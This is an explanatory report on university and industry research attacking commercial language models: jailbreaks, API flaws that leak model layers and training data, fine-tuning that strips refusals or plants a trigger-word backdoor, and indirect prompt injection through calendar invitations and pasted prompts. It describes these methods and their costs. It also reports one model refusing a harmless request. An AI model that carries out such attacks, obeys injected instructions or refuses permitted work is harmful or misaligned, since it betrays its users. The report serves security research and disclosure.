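Combinations of attacks were the most successful. The strongest worked on 94% of the 32 requests to GPT-4, and another worked on 84% of those to Claude. For every request, at least one attack worked on each model. Claude v1.3 was vulnerable to the other methods but resisted all the role-play attacks, probably because Anthropic had trained it against them. It was overcautious, though, and refused even a harmless request in the same style.

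Wei and colleagues concluded that a safeguard needs to be about as sophisticated as the model it protects, because a weak filter cannot flag a request it cannot interpret. The same concern applies in principle to OpenAI's two-stage classifiers. If an attack hid its topic from the fast first classifier but not from the main model, the more capable second classifier would never check it.

The Berkeley team could not inspect the closed models, so its evidence for the two causes is indirect, but *Jailbroken* remains influential. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls *Jailbroken*'s explanation a prominent hypothesis, but notes that researchers still do not understand well why safeguards fail against particular attacks. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests whether, as this explanation implies, attacks that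 a model resists individually can succeed when combined.

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), at Brown University, found a particularly simple case of mismatched generalization. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, they used Google Translate to translate the 520 harmful AdvBench instructions into other languages, sent them to GPT-4 and translated the answers back. GPT-4 engaged with fewer than 1% of the instructions in English, 53% in Zulu and 43% in Scots Gaelic.

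An attacker who could try each of four low-resource languages (ones with little text available for training) got an answer to 79% of the instructions. The rate was 22% for four languages with a moderate amount of text and 11% for four with a lot. The attacker had the same number of tries with each group, so persistence alone does not explain the gap.

The answers were often poor, though. In Hmong and Guarani, about two-thirds were unclear, frequently because GPT-4 only identified the language or translated the request. Even the successful answers had less detail than those from a popular English role-play prompt called AIM. The 79% therefore measures how often GPT-4 failed to refuse, and an attacker would have got usable help less often.

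The Berkeley team reported its findings to OpenAI and Anthropic, which acknowledged them. It names no resulting fix, but the Brown paper happens to provide a clue. Yong and colleagues reran some of the Berkeley attacks on the June 2023 version of GPT-4:

| Attack | Wei and colleagues, earlier GPT-4 | Yong and colleagues, June 2023 GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Base64 | 9% to 34%, depending on the variant | 0.2% |
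| Agreeable opening | 22% | 2.5% |
| Forbidding refusal phrases | 25% | 12% |
| AIM role-play prompt | 75% | 56% |

The Brown group suggests that OpenAI may have added defenses against these attacks. If so, the private report may have helped, but OpenAI would have had to act on it quickly, since this version came out a month before the Berkeley paper. Oddly, AIM, then the top-voted prompt on a public jailbreak site, survived better than the more academic attacks. That would make sense if OpenAI was responding to the report, but also if broader safety training happened to cover encodings. This is evidence of the second kind, a change after a private report, but it is much weaker than the evidence for the suffixes.

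The Brown group also told OpenAI about the translation attack before publishing, but its paper doesn't describe a response, so the study can't be placed on the scale.

### Letting one model attack another

GCG needs a GPU and the model's weights, while writing jailbreaks by hand takes a lot of time. Chao and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania designed Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR) to avoid both. It uses an attacker model, a target and a judge.

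1. The attacker receives a harmful goal and writes a request designed to achieve it.
2. The target answers without seeing any earlier attempts.
3. The judge decides whether the answer is a jailbreak.
4. If it is not, the attacker reviews the failed attempt, explains how to improve it and writes another.

The standard setup runs 30 of these conversations in parallel, for up to three rounds each, so it uses at most 90 queries per goal. PAIR achieved 88 of 100 goals on Vicuna, 73 on Google's Gemini Pro, 51 on GPT-3.5 and 48 on GPT-4, but only four on Meta's Llama 2, three on Claude Instant and none on Claude 2. These numbers are rough, because the judge missed 47% of the jailbreaks that human graders found in a test set and wrongly flagged 7% of the other answers.

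The "twenty queries" in the paper's title counts only successful attacks. Those took 23.7 queries on average against GPT-4, but each of the 52 failures used all 90. The total was about 5,800 queries for 48 jailbreaks, or 121 each, which is still far fewer than GCG's 256,000 evaluations for a single goal. On Vicuna, PAIR took 34 seconds and cost about three cents per jailbreak, while GCG took nearly two hours on a high-end GPU.

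Refinement seems to matter less in PAIR than the method's name suggests. Most jailbreaks came in the first or second round, and adding many more rounds eventually made the results worse because the attacker got stuck repeating itself. Role-play prompts alone found 82 of the 88 jailbreaks on Vicuna, so much of PAIR's strength may come from quickly writing many different stories.

PAIR's requests are harder to filter than GCG's suffixes because they read like ordinary language. The perplexity filter that nearly stopped GCG on Vicuna only reduced PAIR's success rate from 88% to 81%. PAIR requests that broke GPT-4 also worked 44% of the time on Gemini Pro, but almost never on the Claude models.

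Chao and colleagues don't describe any response from companies. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis with a chapter on PAIR, presents the method as a general template for red teaming, and OpenAI now also runs automated attackers against its own models. But OpenAI could easily have got the idea elsewhere, since Ethan Perez and colleagues published a paper in 2022 on using language models to red-team other language models. PAIR clearly influenced other researchers, but any influence on companies is a guess.

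### Ordinary persuasion

PAIR's attacker used appeals to logic and authority. A group centered on the Wharton School, also at Pennsylvania, tested whether persuasion works when a person writes the request, without any search. The group used seven principles of persuasion from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author of the study.

In *Call Me A Jerk* (2025), Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues tested persuasion techniques on GPT-4o mini. They asked it to insult the user or to explain how to make lidocaine, a regulated anesthetic. It complied with about 33% of the plain requests and 72% of those that used a persuasion technique.

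OpenAI replied that it had retired GPT-4o mini in May and that newer models used a different kind of safety training, according to Particle News' *University of Pennsylvania study shows persuasion can bypass ChatGPT guardrails*. OpenAI had retired the model before the study came out, so its reply is not evidence that the study influenced the company. The point about newer models is a fair objection, which the group's next study addressed.

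In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which reason before answering. They asked the models how to make six regulated substances, including a steroid, an opiate and a stimulant. For each of seven principles of persuasion, they wrote a persuasive prompt and a control prompt of similar length and tone. They ran every combination of model, substance, principle and prompt 500 times, for a total of 126,000 conversations.

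Compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%. This includes partial compliance, in which a model gives some chemical steps but leaves out details such as temperatures (Dolan, 2026, *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*).

| Principle | What the persuasive prompt added | Control | Persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | A famous expert makes the request | 25% | 35% |
| Commitment | An easier, related request comes first | 47% | 83% |
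| Liking | Praise | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | A favor comes first | 24% | 31% |
| Scarcity | Time is running out | 54% | 63% |
| Social proof | Other people do the same | 57% | 76% |
| Unity | A family tie or shared identity | 23% | 45% |

All three models were more compliant on average for every principle, and 19 of the 21 differences were statistically significant. Among the largest effects, a claimed family tie raised Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance from 6% to 66% in one test, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards*.

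The exact wording seems to matter at least as much as the principle. The control prompts for social proof got more compliance than the persuasive prompts for authority, liking, reciprocity or unity, so the researchers warn against ranking the principles. Without commitment, the average increase falls from 16 percentage points to about 12. *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025), a separate study of the same seven principles, found that different models are susceptible to different ones.

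The group used a pilot to select substances that the models sometimes refused and sometimes helped with. This is a sensible way to detect an effect, since persuasion can't increase compliance where a model already complies every time. But it means the study measured borderline requests, so it provides little evidence about whether flattery could get a model to help with a biological weapon.

Newer models also recognized some of the tactics. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that compliance dropped sharply when this happened, and the researchers had to make their cues subtler, for instance by burying a deadline in a long list of dull technical information. The 16-point increase therefore comes from prompts the researchers had adapted to these models, and a clumsier attempt might do worse than a plain request.

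Meincke and colleagues report no change by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google in response to the larger study, so its influence is unknown.

### Attacks on guarded flagship models

The Wharton group tested smaller, cheaper models, and the 2023 targets had far less protection than today's flagship models. Both approaches have probably become harder, but by different amounts.

Transfer from open models is harder when a company also runs classifiers, because a suffix has to get past both them and the main model, and the attacker has gradients for neither. If a suffix had a 35% chance of getting past the model and a 10% chance of getting past a classifier, and these were independent, it would succeed only 3.5% of the time. Zou and colleagues expected such detectors to fail, because attackers had beaten every similar detector for images by attacking it and the main model together. Such a joint attack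 is much easier for someone who can inspect the detector. An attacker who can't could train an imitation of the classifier on its decisions, but collecting them would take many blocked requests, which account monitoring could detect.

Experts, at least, can still find jailbreaks by querying a model. The UK AI Security Institute developed universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's classifiers using only feedback on whether each attempt was flagged, which is roughly what a PAIR attacker gets from its judge. But simple and familiar attacks do poorly. GPT-6 Astra's own refusals stopped most of OpenAI's fixed set of cybersecurity attacks.

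PAIR would also cost much more now. At the 6.8 cents per attempt estimated earlier for a flagship model, using all 90 queries on one goal would cost about $6, and a run of 100 goals with no successes would cost about $600. A university group could afford that, but the provider might ban its account for sending 9,000 harmful requests.

Classifiers concentrate on a few dangerous subjects, and some academics think jailbreak research does too. Haohan Wang, a professor at the University of Illinois, argues that people rarely ask a chatbot how to build a bomb. He would rather test requests about suicide or manipulating a partner, according to Illinois News Bureau's *Illinois information sciences researchers develop AI safety testing methods*.

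Wang and his doctoral student Haibo Jin attacked the moderation filters that screen models' answers, using requests about hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm. They also proposed two countermeasures that reduced the attacks' success rate to zero in their tests. The Illinois account doesn't mention any company adopting them. In another paper, their group got models to answer harmful questions by hiding the questions in academic jargon and fake sources. The first author of that paper was an undergraduate, Advait Yadav.

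On some subjects, an attacker may not need a jailbreak. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, asked recent models to argue for harmful positions on topics such as radicalization, without disguising the requests. GPT and Claude models almost never complied, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request. Since the team's earlier tests, GPT and Claude had improved while Gemini had got worse. The earlier tests may not explain the improvement, since Google had access to them too.

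## Flaws in what the API exposes

Outsiders can check a company's response to an API flaw more easily than its response to a jailbreak paper, which they often have to guess. If the company removes a setting or starts rejecting a kind of request, any customer can confirm the change by trying again. The best-documented cases date from 2023 and early 2024, when researchers used ordinary API features to recover part of a model, extract text it had memorized and train away its refusals.

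### Recovering a model's last layer

Companies often keep the size of their models secret. One clue to it is the model's width. Before a language model picks its next token, it condenses the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden vector, and the width is the length of that list. The model then multiplies the hidden vector h by a fixed matrix of weights W, which has one row per token in the vocabulary and one column per number in h:

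scores = W × h

GPT-4 had a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, while the first LLaMA models, whose details Meta published, had widths of 4,096 to 8,192. A model with a vocabulary and width of these sizes computes 100,000 scores, one per token, from a few thousand numbers, so the scores can't vary independently, and the pattern in them reveals the width.

In a toy model with a vocabulary of four tokens and a width of two, the attacker can see the scores but not W or h.

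| Token | Row of W | Score on prompt A, h = (3, 1) | Score on prompt B, h = (1, 2) | Score on prompt C, h = (5, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| dog | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| fish | (1, 1) | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| bird | (2, −1) | 5 | 0 | 10 |

On prompt A, for example, "bird" scores 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. Every score on prompt C is twice the score on A minus the score on B, so the third column adds no new information, and neither would a fourth or fifth. The number of independent columns is called the rank. The rank can never exceed the width, and with enough varied prompts the two are almost always equal, so the attacker can conclude that this model's width is two. In a real model, rounding errors blur the pattern, so the attacker collects more prompts than the likely width and looks for the point where additional columns add only noise. On an open model with a width of 2,048,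 this method gave 2,047.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, applied this to OpenAI's models. The API returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but its logit bias setting let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, for instance to ban a word. The team used it to push four tokens at a time into the top five, next to a fixed reference token, and then subtracted the boost. Repeating this across the vocabulary gave the full set of scores.

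| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering W |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI gave permission in advance and confirmed that every width was correct. It asked the team not to publish the two GPT-3.5 widths, and the team deleted its data afterward.

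The attack does not recover W exactly. In the toy model, doubling every weight and halving every hidden number would produce the same scores, so an outsider can't tell the two versions apart. The attack also stops at the last layer, because the earlier ones involve more than a single multiplication. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer, but they wanted to show that an outsider could take a precise part of a commercial model.

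### Who found it and what changed

Ten of the 14 authors worked for companies, nine at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI. The other four were at ETH Zurich, the University of Washington and McGill. An entirely academic team at the University of Southern California found the same flaw independently, so finding it did not require company insiders. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) spent less than $1,000 on GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that its width was at most 4,600 to 4,650. Since widths are usually powers of two, they guessed 4,096 and suspected that some corrupted outputs had inflated the estimate, but they had no way to check. The first team could confirm its result because OpenAI cooperated.

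The larger team had known the method since 2020 but only realized in October 2023 that it would work on commercial APIs, according to its blog post, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). The team notified the affected companies in December. Google changed its API after a 90-day disclosure period, OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024, and the paper came out later that month. Both companies limited requests that combined logit bias with log-probabilities. The attack remained possible without the combination, but cost about ten times as much. Anthropic did not need to change its API because it had never offered logit bias.

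The paper states that OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response to the attack, and employees of both companies signed it. This is very good evidence of influence, just short of the top of the scale because neither company seems to have said so officially. Finlayson and colleagues, who had a rival claim to the credit, also linked OpenAI's restriction to the other team's report.

However, it is less clear that the change was an improvement. The USC team called the leak a feature because the pattern in a model's scores works as a signature, which customers could use to detect unannounced updates. If the scores changed but the signature did not, the company had probably edited a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model, whereas a change in both probably meant that it had retrained the whole model or replaced it. This would be very useful to researchers who need to know whether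 they are still testing last month's model. Finlayson and colleagues also argued that knowing the width would not help a competitor copy the model or improve its own. If they were right, OpenAI and Google closed a fairly harmless leak and made a promising auditing tool much more expensive to use.

Most API providers have since removed logit bias and now reveal the log-probability of only the token the model picks, according to *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The group, mostly at Carnegie Mellon, showed that this still leaks some information. To estimate a model's width, they used unusual prompts that make its next token very unpredictable, sampled each prompt many times, and kept the tokens that appeared under every prompt. On 32 open models, their width estimates were off by 23% on average, and only four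 were exactly right. They also estimated the number of layers from response times, with larger errors.

The new attack is much less practical. It takes more than 200 billion tokens for a model with billions of parameters. That would cost at least $20,000 if all of them were input tokens at the GPT-6 Luna price of $0.10 per million, and $1.6 million at flagship prices. The restrictions have worked fairly well, since an attacker would now pay far more for a much rougher answer.

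### Getting ChatGPT to recite its training data

Language models memorize some of their training text. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues extracted hundreds of verbatim passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Memorization matters for privacy because training data scraped from the web includes people's names, addresses and phone numbers.

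ChatGPT at first seemed much less likely to reveal its training data. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT, random snippets of Wikipedia to continue. Only 0.02% of the tokens it produced belonged to passages copied from known web text, compared with 0.85% for a sibling model without the chat training. The chat model may have memorized very little, or it may have memorized just as much but learned to answer questions instead of continuing the text it was given.

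The second explanation was right. When the researchers asked the model to repeat a single word indefinitely, it did so several hundred times, then drifted into unrelated text. Most of this was nonsense, but some came word for word from the training data. The attack produced memorized text about 150 times as often as the Wikipedia snippets had. The word "company" worked more than 100 times as well as "know", and words that the model splits into several tokens did not work at all.

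The team spent $200 and recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages, including poems, computer code and personal details. About 17% of the outputs it checked contained memorized personal information, such as an email signature with contact details.

A model can also invent a convincing email signature, so the team had to show that the text was real. OpenAI does not publish its training data, so the researchers combined four public collections of web text into a nine-terabyte database and counted a passage only if at least 50 tokens in a row matched exactly. They chose 50 because news articles written after the collections were made never shared more than 25 tokens in a row with them, apart from quotations. A match proves that the passage was on the web. It does not prove that OpenAI trained on that copy, but 50 identical tokens are very unlikely to be a coincidence. The database also misses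 much of the text that is online. When the team searched Google by hand for 494 outputs, it found 150 of them, while the database contained only 70.

Seven of the ten authors had a Google DeepMind affiliation, three of them alongside a university post. The others were at Cornell, Berkeley and ETH Zurich. A later version of the paper credits Milad Nasr and Nicholas Carlini, both then at DeepMind, with the word-repetition experiments, and Carlini with the database. Staff at a competitor of OpenAI therefore did most of the central work, but they used only public data and an ordinary API. A university group could in principle have done the same, and would mainly have needed the computing resources to search nine terabytes.

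### A filter with a revealing gap

The team discovered the flaw on July 11, 2023, told OpenAI on August 30 and published in November, after giving the company 90 days. 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’* reported that by early December, ChatGPT was flagging requests to repeat a word forever as possible violations of its rules. Chakravarti (2023), in *ChatGPT will take serious offense*, noted that OpenAI's written rules did not mention such requests.

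The best evidence about the repair comes from Dropbox, which uses OpenAI's models in its products. *Bye Bye Bye* (Breitenbach and Wood, 2024) describes the company's tests. On January 4, 2024, the API rejected a prompt that repeated one token many times. A few days later, it still accepted prompts that repeated a pair of tokens. One made GPT-3.5 reproduce software documentation, and another made GPT-4 reproduce part of the Book of Genesis. Dropbox reported this on January 24. OpenAI confirmed the vulnerability, and by January 29 it was blocking repeated pairs too.

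That gap makes it much easier to attribute the first filter to the report from Nasr and colleagues. Dropbox had published research that summer on how repeated sequences confused the model, and several independent researchers had seen the same odd behavior in August without realizing that the text was training data. But the filter blocked repeated single tokens, which Nasr and colleagues had emphasized, and missed a close variant that they had not reported. If OpenAI had discovered the problem independently, or had fixed its general cause, the variant would probably have failed too. This is an unusually convincing example of a change after a private report. The Dropbox report is an even stronger example, because OpenAI confirmed the finding and closed the gap within five days, but it came from a company, not a university.

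OpenAI had blocked one way of extracting memorized text, but the text was still in the model. Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) extracted it again through fine-tuning in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*. They trained GPT-3.5 on 1,000 examples of continuing a text instead of chatting about it, using passages the first attack had recovered. Almost 24% of the model's outputs then contained memorized text that was not in those examples. The same attack extracted memorized text in about 20% of outputs from GPT-4, which had resisted the original attack. The fine-tuning experiments cost $3 on GPT-3.5 and $30 on GPT-4.

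Fine-tuning also gave the attackers more control. They could supply the opening of a particular document and check whether the model continued it correctly, and GPT-4 reproduced parts of several New York Times articles this way. Javier Rando, on a doctoral fellowship at ETH Zurich, ran the fine-tuning experiments, so a university contributed much more to this part of the project. But the work also depended on OpenAI, which provided free credits and access to GPT-4 fine-tuning, then available only to selected researchers. According to the paper, OpenAI had patched the repetition attack, but the fine-tuning attack looked harder to fix without major changes to the API.

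Repetition also worked on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, but poorly. The model stopped repeating the word and produced other text in 44% of 3,750 attempts, yet the team found text from only 23 training documents, at a cost of $113. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) later combined repetition with a way of hiding requests from input filters. Gemini 2.5 Flash still produced other text, while GPT-5 mini kept repeating the word. The experiment did not attempt to recover training data, so GPT-5 mini's resistance to this attack does not show that it had memorized less.

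### Training refusals away

Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards. In August 2023, OpenAI began to let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo. Two months later, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng et al., 2023) showed that fine-tuning the model on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, undid most of its refusal training.

The team tested the model before and after fine-tuning on 330 harmful requests from 11 categories that OpenAI's or Meta's rules prohibited. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share that got a 5.

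| Fine-tuning data | Harmfulness rate before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% |
| 10 examples of an obedient persona | 0% | 87.3% |
| Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Dolly, a similar set | 4.5% | 23.9% |

(The starting rates differ because each test used the background instructions that went with its training data.)

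The persona examples contained nothing harmful. They taught the model that it was an assistant that always obeys, and showed it carrying out innocent requests. Giving the original model the same persona in a prompt did not work, so the effect depended on the training.

The results for Alpaca and Dolly are more worrying for ordinary customers. A school that fine-tunes a model on tutoring conversations could weaken the model's refusals without knowing it. The effect was much smaller than with deliberate attacks, and fewer than a third of the harmful requests got responses with the worst grade. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may partly forget its safety training, or that training it to be more helpful may conflict with its training to refuse.

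OpenAI already screened customers' training data but flagged none of the 100 harmful examples. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to grade them, it gave every one the highest harmfulness score, so a much better filter was possible. But a filter based on GPT-4 would have missed the persona examples, which GPT-4 did not flag either.

Adding safety examples to the customer's data helped. When the researchers mixed 100 harmful requests paired with refusals into the 100 harmful examples, the harmfulness rate fell from 91.8% to 23.0%, still more than ten times the original rate. Testing the finished model can also miss harmful behavior. The researchers trained one version to misbehave only when a request contained a few secret words. Its harmfulness rate was 4.2% on the ordinary test and 63.3% with the words added, so a company that ran only the ordinary test would have seen little wrong.

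This finding came from six researchers at Princeton, Virginia Tech and Stanford and one at IBM Research. None worked for OpenAI, and they used a service that any customer could buy.

### Better screening and its limits

Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about their results before publication and wrote that it might add new protections, but they did not identify any. In December 2023, *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* described a filter on the fine-tuning service for GPT-4. The filter stopped some harmful datasets, so the testers sometimes had to mix in innocent-looking examples, but it did not prevent most of their attacks. It may have been stricter than the one Qi and colleagues faced, but it protected a different and more capable model, for which OpenAI might have wanted tighter screening anyway. At best, this is weak evidence that OpenAI tightened its screening after the private report.

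Later attacks aimed to defeat screening altogether. In *Covert Malicious Finetuning*, Halawi, Wei and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-4 on examples that each looked harmless but together taught it to understand a code and reply in it. The model then acted on 99% of the harmful requests they sent in that code. Inspecting the dataset would not have revealed the attack, and neither would ordinary safety tests, since the model behaved normally unless someone used the code. Classifiers on its inputs and outputs missed it too. The team, from Berkeley and MIT, included all three researchers who wrote *Jailbroken*. Their attack effectively turned that paper's idea of mismatched generalization into a training method, by teaching the model a language in which it had never learned to refuse.

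*No, of course I can!* (2025) got around a different defense. Many attacks with harmless data change the first few tokens of an answer so that the model no longer begins with a refusal. A company can block these by having the original model write the opening and the fine-tuned model continue. The new attack exploited the standard wording of refusals by training the model to answer after one. It succeeded on 57% of harmful requests to GPT-4o and 72% of those to Claude Haiku. The software company ServiceNow, whose researchers worked on the paper, reported in *Using harmless data to bypass AI alignment* that the attack on GPT-4o needed 1,000 examples and cost less than $100.

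OpenAI paid a bug bounty for this finding, so it evidently considered the report valuable. The payment does not show that OpenAI fixed the flaw, and neither account describes a fix.

OpenAI is now ending fine-tuning for its API customers, which will stop these attacks on its service far more thoroughly than any filter. Under OpenAI's schedule, organizations that had never used fine-tuning lost access on May 7, 2026, and those that had not recently used a fine-tuned model lost it on July 2. The remaining customers can start new training jobs until January 6, 2027, according to an email quoted in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*.

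There is little evidence that three years of university attacks led to this decision. Tessl, a software vendor, links the closure to newer models needing less fine-tuning, and a customer in the forum thread guessed that OpenAI wanted to save money. Security may have contributed, since a service that is expensive to police and less useful than before is easy to give up. Without a statement from OpenAI, the closure does not belong on the scale.

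The closure will also prevent outsiders from checking whether OpenAI's current models have the same weakness, but researchers can still study it on open-weight models. Qi and colleagues also ran their experiments on Meta's Llama 2, where ten harmful examples raised the harmfulness rate from 0.3% to 50%. Some of the attacks may no longer need fine-tuning. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that attackers can now use codes like those of the Berkeley and MIT team without training the model first.

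## Prompt injection against assistants that read and act

In most of the attacks described so far, the attacker is the person using the model. Strangers can also attack an assistant that reads web pages, mail or calendars, because anyone who can put text in those sources can try to give the assistant instructions.

### How content turns into a command

Companies call a model an agent when it can use tools, such as programs that search a mailbox or book a meeting. Suppose a student asks an agent what is on her calendar tomorrow. A friend has invited her to a study group and, in the invitation's title, also asks any AI assistant to end its answer with a joke about penguins.

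1. The app sends the model the student's question and a list of available tools.
2. The model requests tomorrow's events.
3. The app runs the calendar tool and adds the event titles to the model's input, with a label that marks them as tool output.
4. The model processes the question, the label and the titles as one continuous stream of text.
5. Training has taught the model to follow requests, and one of the titles contains a request, so the answer may end with a penguin joke.

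The friend needed only the student's email address. The joke is harmless, but if the assistant can also send mail or unlock a door, someone could write a title that instructs it to do so.

Ordinary software can avoid this problem by keeping commands and data apart. A well-written database program treats anything typed into a customer's name field as a name, even if it is a command. A language model has no equally firm boundary. The label in step 3 marks where the text came from, but the model has to learn to treat text according to its label, and it does so imperfectly.

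### The 2023 warning

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) called this indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. They worked at Saarland University, the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security and the security company sequire technology. People already knew that users could override a chatbot's instructions by typing new ones. The group pointed out that an attacker could override them without talking to the chatbot. They first posted the paper in February 2023, a month before OpenAI announced plugins that connected ChatGPT to outside services.

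They listed several ways to deliver the text. An attacker could put it on a web page and wait for a search to find it, email it to someone whose assistant reads their mail, or trick a user into pasting it. The attacker could also use a short injection to make the model fetch a longer one from elsewhere. The possible harms included data theft, fraud, biased summaries and worms, which spread themselves from one user to the next.

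Their best evidence came from Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read whatever page was open in the Edge browser. Instructions on the page, even ones the user could not see, affected its answers. The group tested many of the other attacks on applications it had built itself with GPT-4. Those tests showed what could go wrong once companies built similar products, but did not reveal flaws in existing ones.

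OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, ranked prompt injection first on its 2023 list for language-model applications and again in the 2025 edition. Companies also began to test for it. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes on his blog how Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, on about 600 scenarios involving coding, web browsing and tasks such as email. In Anthropic's tests of computer use, the model resisted 71% of attacks by itself and 89% with additional safeguards. Willison was unimpressed because an attacker who fails nine times out of ten can try again.

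It is difficult to say how much of this testing is due to Greshake and colleagues. The clearest link is to a government agency, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests for what it calls agent hijacking and cites their paper when it defines the term. Companies could have learned about the problem from hobbyists, who were publishing similar attacks in 2023, so Anthropic's tests are weak evidence of the paper's influence.

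### A calendar invitation to Gemini

Two years later, in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked Google's Gemini assistants on the web, on phones and in Google Assistant. Millions of people had connected Gemini to their mail, calendars and homes. Ben Nassi and Stav Cohen are academics at Tel Aviv University and the Technion, respectively, and Or Yair works for the security company SafeBreach.

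The attacker sends the victim an invitation, an email or a shared document containing instructions for Gemini. The victim later asks Gemini an ordinary question, such as what meetings are coming up, and Gemini loads the attacker's text along with the real events. In several scenarios, Gemini did not act on the instructions until the victim made another routine reply. A safeguard that watched for suspicious actions only immediately after Gemini read outside content could have missed the delayed action.

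The team rated 14 scenarios with a method adapted from a car-security standard. Each scenario got an impact score, set by the worst of its financial, operational, safety and privacy effects, and a likelihood score, which averaged six factors such as the expertise and equipment required. The team then estimated how its proposed defenses would change the ratings if a company adopted them.

| Scenario | Risk | Estimated risk with defenses |
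|---|---|---|
| Streaming video of the user, opening windows, stealing emails, spreading a worm | Critical | Medium |
| Stealing meeting details, phishing | Very high | Medium |
| Showing offensive content, switching on a boiler, controlling lights, locating the user | High | Low |
| Sending spam, deleting events, downloading a file | Medium | Very low |
| Spreading disinformation | Low | Very low |

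Ten of the 14 scenarios, or 71%, were rated high or worse (the paper gives 73%). The team says an attacker could build the worm from the email theft.

The right-hand column is much less certain than the middle one, because the team never tested the defenses. It assumed that, with the defenses in place, an attacker would need a cluster of GPUs, advanced AI skills, inside knowledge of the safeguards and several months of work. These assumptions give an average likelihood score of 7/6, or 1.17, and anything below 1.2 counts as "unlikely". If the attacker needed only a few weeks, the score would rise to 1.33, and all six scenarios now rated medium would become high. The proposed defenses also differ from the ones Google adopted, so the column does not show how safe Gemini is today.

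The team reported the attacks on February 22, 2025, through Google's bug bounty, and also contacted Google employees it knew. Google asked for 90 days. In a statement that the team printed in the paper, Google described a "focused, high-priority effort" in response and listed the results:

- Gemini now asks the user to confirm more kinds of sensitive action, including control of devices.
- It is better at detecting and removing suspicious links.
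- A classifier looks for malicious instructions in the content that Gemini reads.

Google reran the original attacks along with many variations and concluded that the defenses worked, but did not publish the results. It also called the scenarios theoretical, although the researchers had filmed them on their own accounts.

This is the strongest kind of evidence on the scale, because the company itself attributes a change to the finding. The report probably affected the timing more than the design, since Google wrote that it had accelerated mitigations already in progress. Users might eventually have got similar protections without the report. Universities share the credit with SafeBreach.

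### A pasted prompt in Le Chat

Nassi and colleagues wrote their instructions in plain English, which a victim might notice. *Imprompter* (2024), by a group at UC San Diego and Nanyang Technological University, used instructions that looked like gibberish to a person but that a model would follow. The group computed them by adapting greedy coordinate gradient, the search method that Zou and colleagues had used for jailbreaks.

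The instructions told an assistant to pick out personal details from the conversation and put them in the web address of an image. When the chat app tried to display the image, it sent the address, including the details, to the attacker's server, and the user saw almost nothing.

The group computed the text on open-weight models and transferred it to two products, Mistral's Le Chat and the Chinese assistant ChatGLM. It tested Le Chat on 25 conversations about things like job and visa applications, using made-up personal details where the originals had been removed. Le Chat produced a working image command every time. On average, it leaked 41% of the personal details, or about three of the seven in a typical conversation. A plain-English version of the instructions produced a working command in only 44% of conversations, though the commands that worked leaked slightly more.

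The attack was unusually easy to transfer to Le Chat because Mistral had published the weights of a model very close to the one behind it. The group warns that the method may not work on a closed model that has no similar open-weight counterpart. The attack also depends on the user pasting the text into the chat. People do paste ready-made prompts they find online without fully understanding them, but this attack is still harder to carry out than one that uses an invitation, which arrives without the user doing anything.

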